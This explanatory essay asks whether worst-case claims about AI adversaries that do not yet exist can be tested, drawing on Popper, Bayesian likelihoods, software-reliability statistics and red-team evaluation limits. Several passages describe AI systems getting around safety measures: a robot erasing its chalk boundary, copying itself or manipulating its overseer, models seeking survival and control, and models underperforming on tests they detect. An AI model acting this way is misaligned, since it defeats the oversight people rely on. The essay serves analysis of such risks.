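# Must worst-case claims about adversaries that do not yet exist be testable?

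## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Most warnings about danger rest on things that have already happened. A bank that buys a better safe, for example, usually knows how thieves opened the last one. But some warnings concern an opponent nobody has observed and a disaster that could happen only once. The leading current example comes from artificial intelligence, where some researchers hold that a sufficiently capable AI would get around any given safety measure. This report calls that view the circumvention claim. Critics call it unfalsifiable. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about the much older question of what evidence a claim needs before people believe it or spend money on it.

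On 12 August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, often called a godfather of AI, said that AI companies' safeguards for keeping humans "dominant" over their systems would not work. The systems would be much smarter than people, he said, and would have "all sorts of ways to get around that" (midian182, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded on LinkedIn with a measure he had urged for years. Engineers would wire AI systems so that they could act only towards set goals and within strict guardrails, including subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as "Don't run people over" (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). Hinton's objection to the companies' safeguards would apply equally to at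 least the first of these guardrails, subservience to humans. It is fair to ask what observation could show that objection to be wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) put much the same question to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the danger more fully.

Hinton's own claim is narrower than it sounds. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that in the same talk Hinton proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts", because most of them would not want to be rid of such instincts. So he doubted measures that restrain an unwilling system, but exempted one that would remove the unwillingness. He also did not treat disaster as certain: two months earlier he had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Other versions of the circumvention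 claim cover every measure anyone could devise, and are made with far more confidence. Anyone who wants to test the claim must first ask which measures it covers and how capable the AI is supposed to be.

### Popper's criterion

The word "unfalsifiable" gets its force from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, a translation of his 1934 German book, Popper (1959) sought to separate empirical science from everything else. The positivists he was arguing against drew that line at verification, holding that a statement had meaning only if experience could conclusively establish it. Popper pointed out that this would exclude the laws of physics, since no finite number of observations establishes a statement about all cases. He proposed instead that a system of statements counts as empirical only if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this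 requirement, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could contradict it. Popper added that a statement tells us more about the world the more possible observations it rules out.

A scientist tests a theory by combining it with facts that everyone accepts and deducing a prediction. If the prediction fails and those facts hold, the theory is false. A successful prediction doesn't prove the theory true, because a later prediction could still fail.

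It follows that claims that something exists are tested differently from their denials, and most of the trouble over threat claims starts from this asymmetry. A single white raven proves "there are white ravens", but no number of other ravens refutes it, since a white one may always be somewhere nobody has looked. The denial, "there are no white ravens", is refuted by a single white raven and cannot be proved by any search. Popper read the laws of nature as statements of this second sort, comparable to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine". Claims that something exists somewhere are therefore verifiable but not falsifiable, and Popper put them, when they stand alone, outside empirical science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists among his reasons for rejecting the positivists' verifiability test that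 it would have admitted "unicorns exist" as scientific.

People who quote Popper often leave out two of his qualifications. First, the asymmetry holds only for statements with no limits of place or time. "There is a white raven in this aviary" is falsifiable, because somebody can search the aviary. Second, an existence claim can become part of science when it belongs to a larger theory that can be tested. Chemists looked in vain for the element with atomic number 72 for years, and found it, naming it hafnium, after Niels Bohr had deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The bare statement that element 72 exists gave them nothing to check. Bohr's theory gave them a description to check, and finding an element that didn't fit would have counted against the theory. Likewise, an account of how a type of lock fails can be tested in a way that the bare claim "there is some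 way to break this lock" cannot.

Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, also conceded that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory. He noted that a defender can always call the experimental results unreliable or say that the discrepancy will vanish as understanding advances, and that people used both arguments to defend Newton's mechanics against Einstein's. His answer was a rule that scientists should not save a theory by such means. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, illustrate the evasion with the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. The speaker can count every Scotsman who goes without sugar as support and dismiss any who takes it as not a true Scotsman, because he has never defined "true". The circumvention claim can become impossible to refute in the same way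 if nobody defines "sufficiently capable".

Applied to one safety measure, the circumvention claim amounts to "there is a way around this, and a sufficiently capable AI would find it". The first half is an existence claim, so a demonstrated break proves it, but the fact that a measure has survived every attack so far does not disprove it. Applied to all measures, the claim is that no safety measure would hold, which looks more like one of Popper's prohibitions. A passage in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* argues that one counterexample is enough to refute sweeping statements of this kind, such as the old one that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine, because they cover every approach anyone will ever think of.

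A flying machine, though, is a counterexample that people can see leave the ground. Nobody can confirm in the same way that a safety measure holds, because observation cannot verify the universal statement that no way around it exists. The general circumvention claim thus contains an existence claim inside a universal one, and no single observation can prove or refute it. "Every poison has an antidote" has the same form. Finding antidotes to a hundred poisons would not prove it, nor would one poison without a known antidote refute it. Yet a toxicologist who learned exactly how a certain poison kills within seconds might reasonably come to doubt it, so evidence can bear on such a claim in a way that Popper's two categories do not capture.

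### Falsifiable, verifiable, testable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could contradict it. "The corner shop never opens on a Sunday" is falsifiable because seeing it open on one Sunday would disprove it, even though no number of closed Sundays could prove it.

A claim is verifiable if some possible observation could establish it. "Somebody, somewhere, still has a copy of that lost photograph" is verifiable because a copy may turn up, but failed searches do not refute it.

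A claim is testable if some observation we could make would shift a reasonable person's confidence in it, up or down. "This coin is slightly biased towards heads" can't be strictly falsified or verified, because fair and biased coins can both produce any sequence of tosses, but a thousand tosses would still change how confident a reasonable person is in it. The observation must also be one we are able to make. Before spacecraft had photographed the far side of the Moon, the claim that it had no large crater was falsifiable in principle, but nobody could test it.

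Popper equated the last of these notions with the first. He wrote of ensuring "the testability of scientific statements; which is to say, their falsifiability", and he denied that successful predictions make a theory even probable. The broader notion comes from a different tradition, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, which treats belief as a matter of degree. A person starts with some probability for a hypothesis and adjusts it as observations come in. The size of the adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

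A claim is testable, in the sense used here, when we can make some observation whose likelihood ratio differs from 1. This ratio is the chance of the observation if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false, and the further it is from 1, the better the test. Suppose a householder thinks there is a 20% chance of mice in her kitchen, which is odds of 1 to 4, and leaves out a piece of cheese overnight. The chance that something nibbles it is 60% if there are mice and 5% if there are none, since a child might eat some. If she finds tooth marks in the morning, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. Multiplying her original odds by 12 gives 12 to 4, so her confidence rises to 75%. If the cheese is untouched, the ratio is 40 divided by 95, about 0.42, and her confidence drops to roughly 10%. Neither result would prove whether there are mice, but either would change her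 confidence. An observation with a ratio of exactly 1 would leave it unchanged, however dramatic the observation looked.

This permissive Bayesian standard has two drawbacks. It makes almost any claim testable to some tiny degree, and two people can disagree about the probabilities that go into the ratio. The nibbled cheese is persuasive only to someone who accepts the 5% figure. People agree much less on such figures for claims about superintelligence than for claims about mice.

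### The opponent and the risk

A worst-case claim is about the most damaging opponent or outcome within some range, rather than the typical one. "Most burglars give up on this lock within five minutes" is a claim about the typical case, and police records bear on it directly. "The best burglar in the country could open it in one minute" is a worst-case claim, and records of ordinary burglars provide little evidence about it. A worst-case claim also depends on the range it covers. The best burglar in the country is a demanding standard, but that person exists, while the best burglar the laws of physics allow may not. A speaker who switches from one to the other has changed the claim.

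An unobserved adversary is an opponent that nobody has seen, either because it may be hiding or because it does not exist yet. These two cases call for different kinds of evidence, though people often treat them as one. If a ministry suspects that it employs a spy, the spy either exists today or doesn't, and investigators can look for traces, though a good spy leaves few. If the ministry worries about the army a neighbour might raise in ten years, there is no army to find, but analysts can reason from the neighbour's factories, its past wars and similar armies. Because the army does not exist yet, the ministry also has time to influence what the neighbour builds. Worries about AI come in both kinds. A system already in use might be concealing what it would do if it had the chance, and a much more capable system might be built later and behave unlike any before it.

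An adversary also differs from a hazard with no aims, because it can change its methods in response to a defence. Floods don't respond to levees, so the record of past floods remains informative whatever engineers build, and the worst case is a rare event, such as a flood that comes once in a thousand years. A burglar who meets a new lock tries the window. Past burglaries may therefore mislead, and the worst case can become the ordinary one, since he will go to the weakest point. Whether advanced AI is more like the burglar or the flood is itself in dispute. Hinton thinks it is more like the burglar. In the Las Vegas talk, as Rogelberg reports, he said that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. The circumvention claim depends heavily on that premise, so evidence for or against the premise also bears on the claim.

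A one-shot risk is one whose first occurrence leaves no chance to learn and try again, so whether a risk is one-shot depends on who would do the learning. A parachute that fails to open is a one-shot risk for the jumper but an ordinary engineering problem for the manufacturer, who can examine the pack and change the design. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, treat this as the central difficulty, because engineers can try out their ideas only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work on stronger AI "on the first try". Barnett and colleagues doubt that the risk is one-shot, since they expect a long run of intermediate systems to learn from. If it is, it rules out the repetition that Popper took for granted when he held that we do not take even our own observations quite seriously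 until we have repeated them.

### Three questions in one word

When somebody calls a threat claim unfalsifiable, the complaint may answer any of three questions, and people slip between them without noticing.

Popper's criterion was meant to decide whether a claim is scientific, which is not directly a question of truth. Herley and van Oorschot mention Linus Pauling's triple-helix model of DNA, which was scientific but wrong, and quote Popper's remark that pseudoscience "may happen to stumble on the truth". Popper also did not think that unscientific statements were nonsense. Even he found the criterion hard to apply. He once classed Darwinism as an untestable "metaphysical research programme" and later took it back.

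A claim's credibility depends on everything that bears on it, including indirect evidence and the quality of the reasoning. "Somewhere there is a species of beetle that no biologist has described" is unfalsifiable by Popper's standard, but it is credible because biologists keep finding new species. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, one contributor argued that enough evidence could in principle change people's minds even about an unfalsifiable view. That is right, but the possibility of such evidence doesn't support a claim when nobody has produced any.

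Whether one may act on a claim depends partly on the stakes and the burden of precaution. A head teacher who gets an anonymous bomb threat may think it is almost certainly a hoax and still empty the school, because losing an hour of lessons does little harm. The same head would not close the school for a year because of the same call. A claim can also be scientific and credible yet warrant no action, like the prediction that the Sun will one day swell and scorch the Earth.

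Critics such as Barnett and colleagues hold that predictions about superintelligence are credible only if they follow from a theory supported by evidence, and that a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They think claims without such support are a poor basis for public policy, though they do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof.

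Defenders answer that it is a mistake to demand a test when the adversary does not exist yet, may be hiding, or would show what it can do only in the disaster itself. They think people should judge the claim by its premises and any indirect evidence, and accept that they may have to act before they have better evidence.

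## Five reasons a claim about a threat can resist testing

Whether defenders can fairly refuse a demand for a test depends on what prevents the test. Neither a seismologist nor a fortune-teller can name the day a prediction will come true, but the seismologist can estimate how often great earthquakes occur, and that estimate can turn out to be wrong. People call threat claims untestable for at least five reasons, each with its own remedy, and several can apply to the same claim.

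### The claim sets no deadline

"This bridge will collapse one day" can never be shown to be wrong, because a bridge that is still standing could always collapse later. Popper's white raven raises the same problem, with unlimited space to search instead of unlimited time to wait. Adding a deadline, as in "This bridge will collapse within ten years," makes the claim testable, because anyone can check whether the bridge is still standing after ten years.

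A warning about AI systems can more naturally set its limit by ability than by date, since nobody knows when they will reach a given level of ability. It can say that no system able to do a particular thing will stay within this safety measure. A speaker who is unsure of the timing can also give a rate. Suppose one engineer puts the bridge's chance of collapse at 2% a year and another at 0.1%. The chance that it stands for 30 years is about 55% on the first figure and 97% on the second, a likelihood ratio of about 0.56. After 30 uneventful years, someone who began undecided between the two engineers would give the first a 36% chance of being right. That is a weak test, but a claim that the bridge will collapse "one day" could not have been tested at all.

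People who issue warnings often avoid dates because a missed date discredits the warning even when the danger is real. That worry is reasonable, but it justifies giving a range or a rate, not omitting the timing.

### The opponent does not exist yet

A locksmith in 1850 could not have tested his best lock against an electric drill. He could have reasoned about the hardness of steel, but to test the lock directly he would have had to wait for the drill or invent it. To test it with a tool he already had instead, he would have needed some reason to think the future tool would be similar.

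A good record against earlier opponents is limited evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied a similar problem in software that controls aircraft and industrial plants, asking how far a method's past successes support trust in the next product made with it. If every project has the same chance of success, and we start with no idea what that chance is, then after n successes in n projects the expected chance of success in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. By the same formula, a safety measure that had held against eight successive AI models would still have a one in ten chance of failing against the ninth.

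Even that figure assumes that the ninth model comes from the same population as the other eight, which anyone who makes the circumvention claim denies. Littlewood and Strigini treat this as a separate source of error because a longer record does not reduce it. They looked for a measure of how similar two software projects are and found none. They could not say, for example, whether building an automatic landing system was enough like building a computerised flight-control system for success at one to be evidence of success at the other. AI researchers have no agreed measure of similarity either. If Barnett and colleagues are right to expect a long run of intermediate systems, each new model will differ only a little from the last, and the record will be stronger evidence. The same doubt applies to stand-in tests, in which researchers try a safety measure on a weaker or artificial system.

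### The opponent would behave well while watched

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions during it. The cars existed and anyone could examine them, but the official test did not reveal how much they polluted in normal driving. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by putting instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

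When an opponent can change its behaviour under testing, testers can observe it in conditions it cannot tell apart from normal use, or examine something it cannot adjust. Both are harder with an AI system that can reason about its surroundings. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Testers can check their method on a reference model they know to be dangerous. But if the model under test recognises the situation and the reference model did not, a clean result is weaker evidence than the check suggests, by an amount that depends on how well the model can hide its abilities.

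### The decisive test would cause the harm

A doctor who suspects that a child has a fatal peanut allergy will not test this by feeding the child peanuts. She may use a skin test instead, because doctors know something about how a small reaction on the skin relates to a large one in the body. If no such test is available, she has to rely on theory.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether theory could test the most extreme claim about AI, that it would cause human extinction. They note that nobody should test this claim by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect experiments typically involve building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if there is one. That leaves formal models, simplified worlds in which researchers can work out what an AI would do.

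The hypothesis they consider, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", is that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. It extends Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no side on whether the hypothesis is true. They assume an AI capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, without claiming that anyone could build one.

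They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will reach the Moon. Bob replies that it is pointing at the Moon's current position and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves. Predicting the flight accurately might require calculus, which neither of them knows, but they can judge Bob's argument with a much cruder model, as long as it includes the directions of the Moon and the rocket, the Moon's motion, and the time the rocket takes to reach the Moon's original position. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for this purpose. Including all these elements is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that has them may still be useless for another reason, such as leaving out the Moon's diameter.

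Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for a representative argument for the law. Each of its four steps (A1 to A4) yields a necessary condition (NC1 to NC4) on any model that could help evaluate it.

| Step in the argument | Reason for it | What a model must include |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect. | Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to ground in physics. | NC1. What people care about must not be a basic element of the model. A world with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails. |
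| A2. An imperfect goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings. | It can take almost anything apart for resources. | NC2. The AI must be able to alter or dismantle virtually everything. A virtual conference venue with inert parts fails. |
| A3. Such disruption, taken to the extreme, would kill everyone. | People need their bodies and environment, and the AI may also want to remove them before they object. | NC3. Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A boat-racing game fails, even if a crash could stand for the captain's death. |
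| A4. Restrictions on the AI will, by default, fail if it is powerful enough. | The real world offers many ways around them. | NC4. At least one such way must exist. An imagined model of Earth inside the game Minecraft fails. |

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate A4, the circumvention claim, with a power-seeking robot whose owners have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a human to carry out its plans elsewhere, turn some of its parts into a second robot that has received no such order, or rub out the chalk. It could also find a method that its designers didn't foresee, such as a way to "hack" the person in charge. NC4 therefore requires at least one of four features: other agents or processes that respond flexibly to the AI, a means for the AI to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the world and so open to attack, or workings of the world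 that the designer doesn't know about.

Two further conditions apply to every argument. The first, NC0, is that whoever made or chose the model aimed for a reasonably accurate picture of the thing under study. Chess meets NC0 as a model of the game people play, but not as a model of war between medieval kingdoms. The second, formal solvability, is that an outstanding team of experts could find strategies for the goals in question and prove them near-optimal. Some variants of poker are formally solvable, but the real world is not. A model that is not formally solvable may still be useful for experiments, but it will not yield rigorous proofs.

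Each of the other conditions seems to make a model more complex and so harder to solve. Poker is solvable partly because the players can't alter their surroundings. Once a model includes breakable surroundings, values with no simple definition, and some way around every restriction, it may be too complicated to prove what a powerful AI would do in it. Experiments may require building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

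Kovarik and colleagues offer this as a possibility and do not prove it. None of the example worlds they use to compare the conditions can be solved formally, but an informative model that can be might still exist. Other sciences also manage with models that nobody can solve exactly. Weather forecasters do, but they learn within days whether a forecast was right. The problem is serious here because there is no such check. Kovarik and colleagues suggest reducing it by splitting the question into independent parts that simpler models can handle. For example, researchers need not define happiness before studying whether a given restriction can survive an attacker that is able to copy itself.

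In a post introducing *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik added that even if the law were true, AI and computer science researchers would probably not have found evidence of the risk with their usual methods. One reader objected that literal extinction was an odd outcome to study, since it depends on things like whether aliens would trade resources for copies of human minds. Kovarik replied that the choice of outcome matters little, because the point is to identify what a model needs before anyone can evaluate such arguments rigorously. If that is right, the lack of a proof that advanced AI is dangerous is poor evidence that it is safe, but it isn't evidence of danger either, since a proof of safety would need an equally rich model.

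### The event is too rare for any feasible sample

Some tests are harmless but would take too long. Suppose a manufacturer tests a smoke alarm 1,000 times and it sounds every time. The alarm may still fail occasionally, and a standard calculation gives an upper limit on how often.

If the alarm fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

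If an alarm has no failures in n trials, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. To lower it to one in a million, the manufacturer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye that radiologists had long used caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the old one, so these results do not show that the new dye is any safer. Winkler and colleagues then show how much the bound depends on prior beliefs. If doctors expected the new dye to be about as risky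 as the old, and were 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, the same 167 patients would lower their 95% limit to 0.11%. Most of the reassurance from that lower limit comes from the prior belief, and people who disagree about AI do not share one.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Kaur applies it to tests in which researchers send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. But test-writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. More fundamentally, the bound holds only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur notes that a clean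 result puts no limit on the rate of harm in real use without a further assumption linking the two.

An adversary makes this worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, so a model that fails once in a million queries would fail about 1,000 times in a billion. The formula assumes queries are independent and leaves out adaptive or adversarial behaviour. An adversary looking for the one prompt in a million that works does not draw prompts at random, and once he finds it, he can use it every time.

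Engineers met the problem of rare failures long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. So to have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, we would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Other evidence, such as a good development process or a mathematical proof about the design, helps somewhat, but they judged that it falls far short of making up for the missing hours of testing. Even if engineers did build software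 that reliable, they would not know it until after a great deal of use.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait about 114 years.

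Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, which was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. If a shared weakness made them fail together a thousand times as often, a century of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would continue to overestimate the system's safety. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program were run on a million test inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli concluded that such experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable software but cannot confirm it for ultra-reliable software.

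The limits on what testing can establish do change. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubt had shifted to whether the simulation and the program that marks its results could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical ceiling. They said the ceiling depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

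*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to extrapolate from a test to queries too rare to appear in it. The method takes the ten test queries most likely to produce a bad response, fits a straight line to how quickly queries become rarer as that likelihood rises, and extends the line. The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight, and with ten data points it is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

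A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones is often more useful than a longer test. Kaur gives an illustrative example of an expert attack that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attack is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous. Testers would need about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model does harm once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000.

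Engineers can also design a system so that each part can be less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidelines told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and so to add separate safety mechanisms.

### Which obstacles excuse a claim

A missing deadline is the only one of the five obstacles that comes from careless wording, so the speaker can fix it by adding a date to the claim. Rewording cannot remove the other four, which arise when the AI has not been built, the AI is hiding, the test would be lethal, or the failure is rare.

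A claim can be excused from a decisive test only if something in the world prevents the test. A missing time limit is not an excuse, because the speaker could have included one. Even if nobody knows when a danger will arrive, the speaker can express that uncertainty as a range of dates or a yearly rate. Without this, listeners cannot tell whether to prepare this year or in a century, and no future event can show them that they prepared for nothing.

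Careless wording can also make a claim seem to face one of the other four obstacles. A speaker who leaves "sufficiently capable" undefined can always say that the real opponent does not exist yet. Similarly, a speaker who never said beforehand what the opponent would be unable to hide can blame every clean test on concealment. Sometimes a whole claim is too dangerous to test but most of its parts are not, and "rare" means little without a rate. To tell whether an obstacle is real, it helps to ask whether the most careful speaker would still face it.

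Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is both vague and dangerous to test. No AI of limited power could refute it, because it concerns goals pursued "to the extreme" and does not say how far that is. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that they left the law loosely defined on purpose. They call it the weak version and distinguish it from a quantitative version that would estimate how much optimisation is needed to cause harm. Such an estimate would remove the vagueness, but a direct test would still risk extinction.

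Even a good reason for not testing a claim does not make the claim more likely to be true. Both sides can also use the same reason, since a developer who promises less than one catastrophe in a billion hours has as much difficulty testing that rate as a critic who doubts it. Aviation authorities concluded that no available method could measure such low rates of software failure, so they certified software on the basis of good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that the rates could not be measured, but objected that good practice gave far less assurance than the authorities needed.

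## What finding no evidence shows when an adversary may be hiding

When an adversary may be hiding, people can disagree about what it means that a search found nothing. Some argue that there is probably nothing there, while others argue that a competent adversary would leave nothing to find. The more likely the search was to detect a hidden adversary, the stronger the first argument is.

Suppose a ministry suspects it employs a spy. Based on similar ministries, its security staff put the chance at 10%. They audit the access records, and the audit raises no alarm. If there is a spy, such an audit raises an alarm 80% of the time. If there is no spy, it still raises one 1% of the time, because honest officials occasionally take the wrong file home.

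Of 1,000 ministries in the same position, 100 would employ a spy, and the audit would miss 20 of those. The other 900 would have no spy, and the audit would find nothing in 891 of them. Of the 911 audits that find nothing, 20 are in ministries with a spy, so finding nothing lowers the chance of a spy from 10% to about 2.2%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The audit has a 20% chance of finding nothing if there is a spy and a 99% chance if there is none. The ratio is about 0.2, which reduces the odds of a spy from 1:9 to about 1:45.

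Now suppose spies are so careful that the audit detects only 5% of them. The audit then finds nothing in 95 of the 100 ministries with a spy, so 95 of the 986 audits that find nothing, or about 9.6%, have missed a spy. The auditors would write the same report in both cases, but in the second the ministry learns almost nothing from it.

### When silence counts

An audit that finds nothing is evidence that no spy is present, provided the audit is more likely to detect a real spy than to raise a false alarm. The larger the gap between those two rates, the stronger the evidence.

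| Chance that the audit notices a spy | Chance of a spy after a quiet audit | Chance of a spy after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% | 90% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 69% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

The last row describes a spy who leaves no trace. Honest colleagues still take files home, so the audit raises an alarm 1% of the time whether he is there or not, and neither result is evidence either way. Likewise, a ministry that has never held an audit has little reason to conclude that it has no spy just because it has seen no sign of one.

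Repeating a weak audit is a poor substitute for running a strong one. If an audit has a 5% chance of catching a spy, it would have to find nothing about 39 times to provide as much evidence that there is no spy as a single audit with an 80% chance that finds nothing. Even that assumes each audit gives the spy a fresh chance of being caught. A spy who has found a way to beat the audit will probably beat it every time, in which case repeating it adds very little evidence.

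The philosopher Elliott Sober used the Law of Likelihood to examine the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence". Under this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. His main example is fossils. If two species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, creatures intermediate between them once existed, so finding a fossil of one favours common ancestry and failing to find one counts against it. But very few animals become fossils, so finding none was likely whether or not the species share an ancestor, and is only weak evidence against common ancestry. The slogan is therefore strictly false, but approximately right in cases like this.

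Sober also discusses a net that cannot hold small fish. A catch of only large fish is no evidence that the lake lacks small ones, because the net would hold only large fish either way. Security staff face the same problem when they judge spies by the ones they have caught, because that sample leaves out any who evaded capture.

He adds that someone who fails to see one thing has usually seen something else, and should reason from a full description of what they saw. "The audit found nothing" could mean that the records looked ordinary, or that a weekend's records were missing. If records go missing in 1% of ministries without a spy and 20% of those with one, the gap is strong evidence of a spy. The feeling that things are "too quiet" is sensible when it rests on something like this gap, which somebody can point to and check.

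The same reasoning shows when a clean test of an AI model is worth citing. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model's rate of harmful answers, one rate being half the other, and asks when a clean record and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence. For a test of 520 prompts, this happens when the higher rate is about one in 750. If the higher rate is one in 100, a clean record favours the safer hypothesis by about 14 to 1, since a model with that rate should have produced about five harmful answers. If the higher rate is one in 10,000, a clean record favours the safer hypothesis by only 1.03 to 1, while a single harmful answer favours the more dangerous one by nearly 2 to 1. People who worry about rare harms are therefore right to give more weight to one failure than to a long clean record.

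### Why silence cannot support a hidden opponent

On 21 February 1942, nearly eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified before a congressional committee in San Francisco. A questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage so far. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that the saboteurs were waiting for a planned moment. Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* argues that the lack of sabotage was evidence against Warren's view, if only slight. A "fifth column" of hidden saboteurs might well hold back for a while, but a population without one is even more likely to commit no sabotage.

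Security planners still reasoned this way in 1944, long after the government had removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast to camps inland and after two more years without proven sabotage. The Oregon Secretary of State's *An Enemy in the Midst* quotes a security plan from that year, in which they wrote that the lack of proven sabotage "confirms the possibility that the Fifth Column is well disciplined". During the war the FBI investigated 19,649 suspected cases of internal sabotage and found none that the enemy had directed.

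Yudkowsky derives a general rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Write H for "there is a spy" and E for "the audit raises an alarm". Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The staff's probability before the audit equals the average of their probabilities after an alarm and after no alarm, weighted by how likely each result is. So if one result would raise the probability, the other must lower it. With the 80% audit, there is an 8.9% chance of an alarm, which would raise the probability to 90%, and a 91.1% chance of no alarm, which would lower it to 2.2%. The weighted average is 10%, where the staff started.

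Anyone who treats the absence of sabotage as evidence of saboteurs must therefore treat sabotage as evidence against them, which nobody does. Yudkowsky also gives an older example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described their trials in 1631. In those trials, a bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, since witches were thought to take care to seem virtuous.

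Concealment is still a legitimate defence. It can raise the likelihood ratio of a search that finds nothing to 1, so that the result doesn't count against the hypothesis, but it cannot raise the ratio above 1, because a search also finds nothing when there is no adversary. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, notes that conspiracy theories are unusual in predicting an absence of evidence in their own favour. That prediction is correct, but the theory that there is no conspiracy makes it too, with fewer assumptions.

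The exception is an adversary who suppresses ordinary false alarms too. A spy who ran the audit office might remove honest mistakes from the record along with his own traces, so an unusually clean record would be some evidence that he exists. But anyone who argues this must also accept that an ordinary number of false alarms would be evidence against there being such a spy, and should preferably say so before seeing the record.

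### What it costs to add "and it hides"

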